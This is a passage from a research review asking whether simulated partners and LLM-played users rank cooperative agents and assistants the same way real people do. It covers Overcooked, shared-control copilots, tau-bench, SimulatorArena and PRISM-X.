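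This explanation needs testing before anyone relies on it. An agent's proxy score also drops when the clone gets stuck, which has nothing to do with how the agent treats people. A direct test would count the soups each partner contributed in games with people. The explanation is probably right if the poorly rated agents are the ones whose human partners did most of the work, and if agents that contributed less also have lower proxy scores.

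An agent that does all the work doesn't reliably please people, either. One participant complained that plain PPO-BC "did everything by himself" and ignored the onions the participant had put out. The person who praised PPO-BC with GAMMA for doing the rest of the work had also left most of the cooking to the agent, but this agent used the onions. A score counts the soups in both games but doesn't measure whether the person's help was of any use.

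### People value predictability and being adapted to

In the written comments from the GAMMA study, Liang and colleagues found that two themes, adaptation and consistency, separated the agents people liked from those they didn't. One participant called FCP with GAMMA "more deliberate in its actions", while plain FCP was called "inconsistent" in another comment.

An erratic agent disrupts a person more than it disrupts a clone. A person who expects the agent to fetch the next dish may start on the onions, and has to change plans if the agent wanders off. The 2019 clone has no memory and so forms no such expectation, which means the agent's detours lower the score only if they cause collisions or delay a soup. Predictability may also explain why people preferred SmartBot in Hanabi. Players have to work out what a partner meant by a hint, which is easier when the partner always hints by the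 same rules.

Adaptation is more complicated, because people report what they think they saw. One participant believed that FCP with GAMMA had learned from them to put onions on the counter. The agent remembers the game so far, so it could have been responding to the participant, but it may have put onions there anyway. People's opinions of an agent depend on such beliefs, whether or not they are correct, and a proxy doesn't have them.

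People seem to notice gradual adaptation when they spend longer with an agent. CooT keeps a record of earlier games, and participants in its study played eight games in a row with each agent. Of the 36 written comments on CooT, nine mentioned explicit adaptation, more than for any other agent. A language model sorted the comments, and the researchers checked its work. A trial with one short game per agent, or a proxy that keeps no record of earlier games, would give CooT little opportunity to show this adaptation.

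People value both adaptation and consistency in a partner, but the two can conflict. An agent that keeps changing to suit its partner may seem inconsistent, while one that never changes is easy to predict but leaves all the adjusting to the person. The CECP questionnaire measures adaptation and consistency separately, so its data could show whether agents that score higher on one score lower on the other.

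People also judge a partner's intentions. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), McKee, Bai and Fiske had 501 people play Coins with several trained agents. Both players collect coloured coins, and a player who takes a coin of the partner's colour gains points but makes the partner lose some. Perceived warmth and competence predicted which agents people said they preferred, beyond what the score predicted.

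After a game, the researchers then let people choose whether to play the next one with the same agent or alone. Again, people's impressions of the agent predicted their choice better than objective performance did. The choice is a useful check on questionnaires, because someone who rates an agent highly out of politeness can still decline to play with it again.

In Overcooked, the players share every reward, so an agent can't profit by harming its partner, and warmth may matter less than it does in Coins. But a person who repeatedly finds the corridor blocked doesn't know the agent's reward and may well think the agent is selfish. None of the five Overcooked studies in the table gave people the option of playing alone. That option would be easy to add in kitchens where one cook can make soup, and it would measure preference in a way that doesn't depend on how people use a rating scale.

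### Could a model predict the ratings?

A team could train a second model to predict ratings from what happens in a game, then apply it to games with a proxy. A simple version would predict the rating that person $i$ gives agent $A$ as

$$\hat r_{iA} = u_i + \beta\,s_{iA} + \gamma_1 x_{iA} + \gamma_2 y_{iA},$$

where $s_{iA}$ is the team's score, $x_{iA}$ is how long the agent blocked the person's way, and $y_{iA}$ is how long the person's onions lay on the counter before the agent used them. The term $u_i$ allows for generous and harsh raters. It is unknown for a new person, but it cancels when the model compares two agents that the same person would rate.

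The model would have to predict ratings better than a simpler one that uses only the score. If including blocking and neglected onions doesn't make its predictions more accurate, the team might as well rank agents by score. The model would also have to predict both how new people will rate agents that others have already rated and how people will rate agents that nobody has rated. The first is fairly easy, because the model can learn that everyone dislikes a certain agent. A team choosing between new designs needs the second.

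The second test needs many agents, but the existing studies have few. The ZSC-Eval participants placed agents in a ranking 2,030 times, but those placements cover only seven agents in two kitchens. The GAMMA study has nine agents, CECP's has six and CooT's has four. A model with three or four adjustable weights can closely fit the average ratings of six or seven agents without learning anything that generalizes.

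None of the five Overcooked studies trained a model on ratings and tested it on new participants. The nearest result comes from CECP and concerns people's reports of their own experience with the game. Zhang and colleagues took a classifier that predicts a simulated partner's stage of training from CECP's internal state and applied it, unchanged, to games with people. The people it classed as late-stage partners reported the most experience on average, though the match was loose. A signal learned entirely from simulated partners can therefore carry over to a questionnaire answer from real people. Skill is probably easier to infer from someone's moves than trust is, since a patient person and an annoyed one may play the same way.

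A model that predicts ratings well from human games could still fail on games with a proxy. If the clone rarely puts onions on the counter, the agent can leave few there unused, and the model will score the agent highly for using its partner's help. Before using predicted ratings to compare designs, a team would have to calculate them from proxy games for agents that people have already rated, and check that they rank the agents in the same order as people's ratings do.

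## Do the rankings agree for robots and language-model assistants?

Outside cooperative games, the best evidence comes from two studies that ranked several language-model assistants with both simulated users and real people. The rankings agreed well for maths tutoring and open conversation, but poorly for document writing, where people rated most of the assistants about equally. The robot studies below mostly compare one form of assistance with no assistance, so they can't show how a larger set of methods would rank.

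### Copilots and drivers

In shared control, a person and a program steer the same machine. The program, or copilot, adjusts the person's commands, for example to help land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander. A copilot can train with simulated pilots, which can crash thousands of times while it learns. Researchers often give these pilots one obvious weakness instead of training them to imitate people. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) uses one pilot that never acts and, for Super Mario, one that makes random mistakes.

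The copilot in *AvE* (2020) learns to keep the spacecraft easy for the pilot to control. Five simulated pilots landed between 0 and 58 times in 100 attempts without the copilot, and all five did better with it.

Similar copilots have helped people. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) trained one with a pilot that imitates human play, which is close to a human proxy. Sixteen people then compared it with a placebo copilot without knowing which was which, and all of them preferred the real one in Lunar Lander. The 17 participants in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics* (2024) rated a copilot above flying unaided on all five qualities in the questionnaire. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), four people landed a drone more often and crashed less with a copilot than without one.

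Each of these human tests ranks only one pair, so a random guess would be right half the time. The pair is also easy to rank, like self-play and a much better agent in Overcooked. A harder test would rank several useful copilots. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* compares the 2018 method with three newer ones using simulated pilots. Repeating that comparison with people would show whether the ranking holds.

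The ranking can also depend on which outcome researchers measure. In the drone study, people flying with the copilot reached the landing pad more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often. Tests with a simulated pilot that takes fewer risks than people could predict one of these results but not the other.

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compares ways for an autonomous car to model a human driver. A black-box model learns from data how the driver acts, while a "theory of mind" model treats the driver as an agent, which restricts what the car has to learn. The paper considers cases where the theory's assumptions are right and cases where they are wrong. Whether those assumptions hold affects any ranking made with simulated drivers, because a simulated driver that follows the theory exactly gives a theory-based car an advantage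 it may not have with people.

*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) compares rule-based and learned models of people in highway driving and in handing objects to a robot. It distinguishes how well a model imitates people from how useful it is for training a robot. Whether a model ranks robots correctly is a third, separate property.

### A prompted user instead of a clone

Researchers can replace an assistant's user by prompting a language model to play a customer or student from a written description. Unlike the Overcooked clones, the model doesn't need recordings of the people it represents. But its developers usually trained it to be a helpful assistant, and some of that behaviour carries over when it plays a user.

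The best-known test of this kind is tau-bench, in which an agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. The simulated customer receives written instructions, and the agent succeeds if it makes the correct changes to the company's database. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role.

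The models were wordier and more cooperative than people. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1% were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's. Models also tended to give more details at once and to complain less. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose models, reaching 77.8%. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes different problems with other simulated customers, which can reveal information too early, invent facts or end the conversation too soon.

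A more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute for people. On an index of overall resemblance to people, the older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 (74.7 versus 73.5 out of 100). When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote one model's instructions to reflect how people had behaved, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, though the test covered only 50 tasks.

People played the customer with only one agent, GPT-5.2, so we can't tell from the inflated success rates whether tau-bench ranks agents wrongly. An easy simulated customer changes the ranking only if it helps some agents more than others. Suppose agent A asks good questions and agent B relies on the customer to volunteer information. When a model plays the customer and volunteers everything, A might succeed on 75% of tasks and B on 78%. With people who leave things out, A might drop to 70% and B to 60%.

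### Equal averages can hide different results

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also tested one agent on tau-bench, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each possible success rate (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50%.

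With American speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the same as with the simulated customer. But at a typical difficulty level, the human and simulated success rates differed by 11.7 points. For all the American participants together, the average difference was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of these participants on tasks where it always failed with the simulated customer, and with 39.0% on tasks where it succeeded with the simulated customer 60% of the time.

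Some of this difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Where the agent failed a task five times out of five, bad luck may have been partly responsible, so its success rate would tend to rise in new runs even with the same simulated customer. Rerunning the 18 tasks would show how much of the gap is due to chance. Luck in the selection can't explain the differences between groups of people, though, because everyone drew from the same tasks.

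The agent succeeded with 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, 11.2 points less than with the other American group. The simulated customer also predicted their results less accurately, with an average error of 20.3 points. The gap in success was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were that old. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

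An agent that is especially good with African American Vernacular English might rank first with people who speak it but have no advantage in a test with a simulated customer who writes standard English. The study tested only one agent, so it can't show whether this happens.

### Nine assistants in two tasks

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) ranked nine assistants using both real people and simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 paid participants got help with a maths problem or a piece of writing and afterwards rated the interaction from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users, and a separate copy of GPT-4o read the resulting conversations and rated the assistants.

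The team tried several ways of prompting the simulated user. Some versions received a profile taken from a real user's conversation, which described how that person wrote, how they responded to the assistant, and what they knew or wanted. The Spearman coefficients for three of them are:

| Simulated user | Tutoring, 27 groups | Tutoring, 9 assistants | Writing, 27 groups | Writing, 9 assistants |
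|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Profile of interaction style | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Full profile | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the results for 27 groups, which reach about 0.7 on both tasks. Each group combines one assistant with one difficulty level or type of document, so these results don't only measure how well the simulated users rank assistants. If people give lower ratings on hard problems, a simulated user that does the same will produce ratings that correlate with theirs even if it can't tell the assistants apart. On the other hand, each group contains only about 17 conversations, so its average rating is noisier than an assistant's overall average.

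*KnowSim* (2026) removes average differences between the levels of its experiment before correlating human and simulated results. Its correlations, each based on 18 group averages, range from 0.08 to 0.49 depending on the task and measure. These are lower than the correlations in *SimulatorArena*, which is a reason to report correlations both before and after removing such differences. The comparison doesn't prove that difficulty inflated *SimulatorArena*'s correlations, because the two studies also use different tasks and simulated users.

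The columns for nine assistants matter most for choosing an assistant. In tutoring, every version of the simulated user reached a coefficient of at least 0.85, which is strong evidence of agreement. In writing, the coefficients ranged from 0.17 to 0.47, and none was high enough to rule out chance. The full profile's coefficient was 0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.41 to 0.84 under the approximation used earlier for Overcooked.

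The difference between the tasks may have more to do with the assistants than with the simulated users. In tutoring, average human ratings ranged from 5.61 to 8.41. In writing, people rated seven of the nine assistants between 8.45 and 8.82, and two small models, Phi-3 small and Phi-3 medium, were clearly behind. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than a point 42% of the time. A second group of people could easily have ranked those seven assistants differently, so the low coefficients in writing are weak evidence against the simulated users.

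The tutoring result may look better than it is because three small models received much lower ratings than most of the others, which made them easy to rank. If the simulated user with the interaction-style profile placed those three correctly and made all its mistakes among the best six, its coefficient would fall from 0.88 for all nine assistants to 0.60 for those six. This is the worst case. By the same calculation, the simulated user without a profile would still reach 0.89 for the best six.

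When GPT-4o rated the conversations with real people, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.83 across the 27 tutoring groups and 0.89 across the 27 writing groups. With simulated conversations, the best correlations were 0.77 for tutoring and about 0.70 for writing. In writing, most of the lost agreement therefore seems to come from simulating the user rather than from using GPT-4o as the rater.

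People's ratings of the assistants didn't always match how well people did with them. Phi-3 medium had the highest share of people giving the correct final answer after tutoring (79%) but the second-lowest interaction rating. Across the nine assistants, the rank correlation between ratings and correct answers is only about 0.30, so a simulated user can't match both human rankings.

### Four models and a preference for long answers

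*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of an assistant: an ordinary Llama model, one trained on preferences pooled from many people, one trained on pooled preferences plus a code for each user's taste, and one given a written description of the user in its prompt. In four rounds, 530 people from 52 countries talked with all four side by side and ranked them without knowing which was which.

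GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and wishes. In one test, it held its own conversations with the four models before ranking them, and its overall order matched the human one: personalised training, pooled training, the ordinary model, then the prompted one. A random order would match one time in 24. In the other test, GPT-4o ranked the models from the participants' own conversations and swapped the top two, giving a Spearman coefficient of 0.8 with the human order. This is a minor error because people's rankings didn't clearly separate those two models (p = 0.31).

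But the models may have been easy to rank because their answers differed in length. In their first response, the two trained models wrote about 355 characters on average, the ordinary model 306 and the prompted model 262. Ranking the models by length alone would have matched the human ranking, except for a tie at the top. People and simulated users both favoured longer answers, to a similar extent. Their agreement on these four models therefore doesn't guarantee that they would agree on models whose answers are equally long.

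Simulated users were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, the average Kendall coefficient between its ranking and the matching participant's was 0.11, compared with 0.57 between participants' own ratings and rankings. GPT-4o identified the person's favourite model 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Averaging over 1,855 rounds can reveal a small shared preference even when most individual predictions are poor. A team could use that average to choose one model for everybody, but not to choose a model for each user.

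GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever model came first in its input, but averaging hid this bias. It ranked the first model best in 45% of rounds and the last in only 7%, while people chose each position 23% to 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order every round, so the bias affected all four models about equally. With a fixed order, it could easily have decided the ranking.

### Ratings from simulated users

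A language model can both talk to an assistant and rate it, so researchers don't have to infer people's opinions from a score alone, as they do with an Overcooked clone. But its ratings also need checking. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 answer the same survey as their human participants. It overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the overall score by 18%, but rated task completion slightly too low. These unequal errors could change a ranking if some agents are pleasant and others get more done.

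Training on human data can reduce some of these errors. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had models rate each assistant reply in the *SimulatorArena* conversations, then compared the average with the real user's rating. Models trained as simulated users matched the real ratings better than prompted models did at every size tested. In *ChatBench* (2025), a simulated user greatly overestimated how often people answer questions correctly with an assistant's help until it was trained on real conversations about 237 other questions. Both studies compare conversations or questions rather than assistants, so neither measures how well simulated users rank assistants.

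*ConvApparel* (2026) comes closer, comparing a good shopping assistant with a deliberately poor one. Simulated shoppers trained only on conversations with the good assistant still showed more frustration with the poor one and accepted fewer of its recommendations, as people did. This is useful evidence that a trained simulated user can respond sensibly to an assistant unlike those in its training data. As with the copilots, though, ranking just two assistants that differ greatly is an easy test.

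### Resembling users and ranking assistants

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things such as web apps, games and design files. They compared each simulated user's ranking of the agents with a ranking based on how the real users had reacted. They also measured how closely each simulated user resembled the real users as a group and the particular user it was meant to represent.

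The ranking from *SimulatorArena*'s simulated user agreed best with the reference ranking, while the team's own simulated user resembled people most closely. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions behind both rankings as acceptance, correction or rejection. If it mislabels reactions to an agent in the same way in both sets of sessions, the rankings will agree more than they should.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also deliberately introduced faults into simulated users to see whether existing tests would detect them. In one case, they told the simulated user to excuse a chosen agent's mistakes and give it warmer feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but the tests adapted from three earlier projects, including *SimulatorArena*, did not detect the fault. In another, they made the simulated user stop too early. Because it had previously talked for longer than real people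 did, this fault made it look more like them on the team's own group measures.
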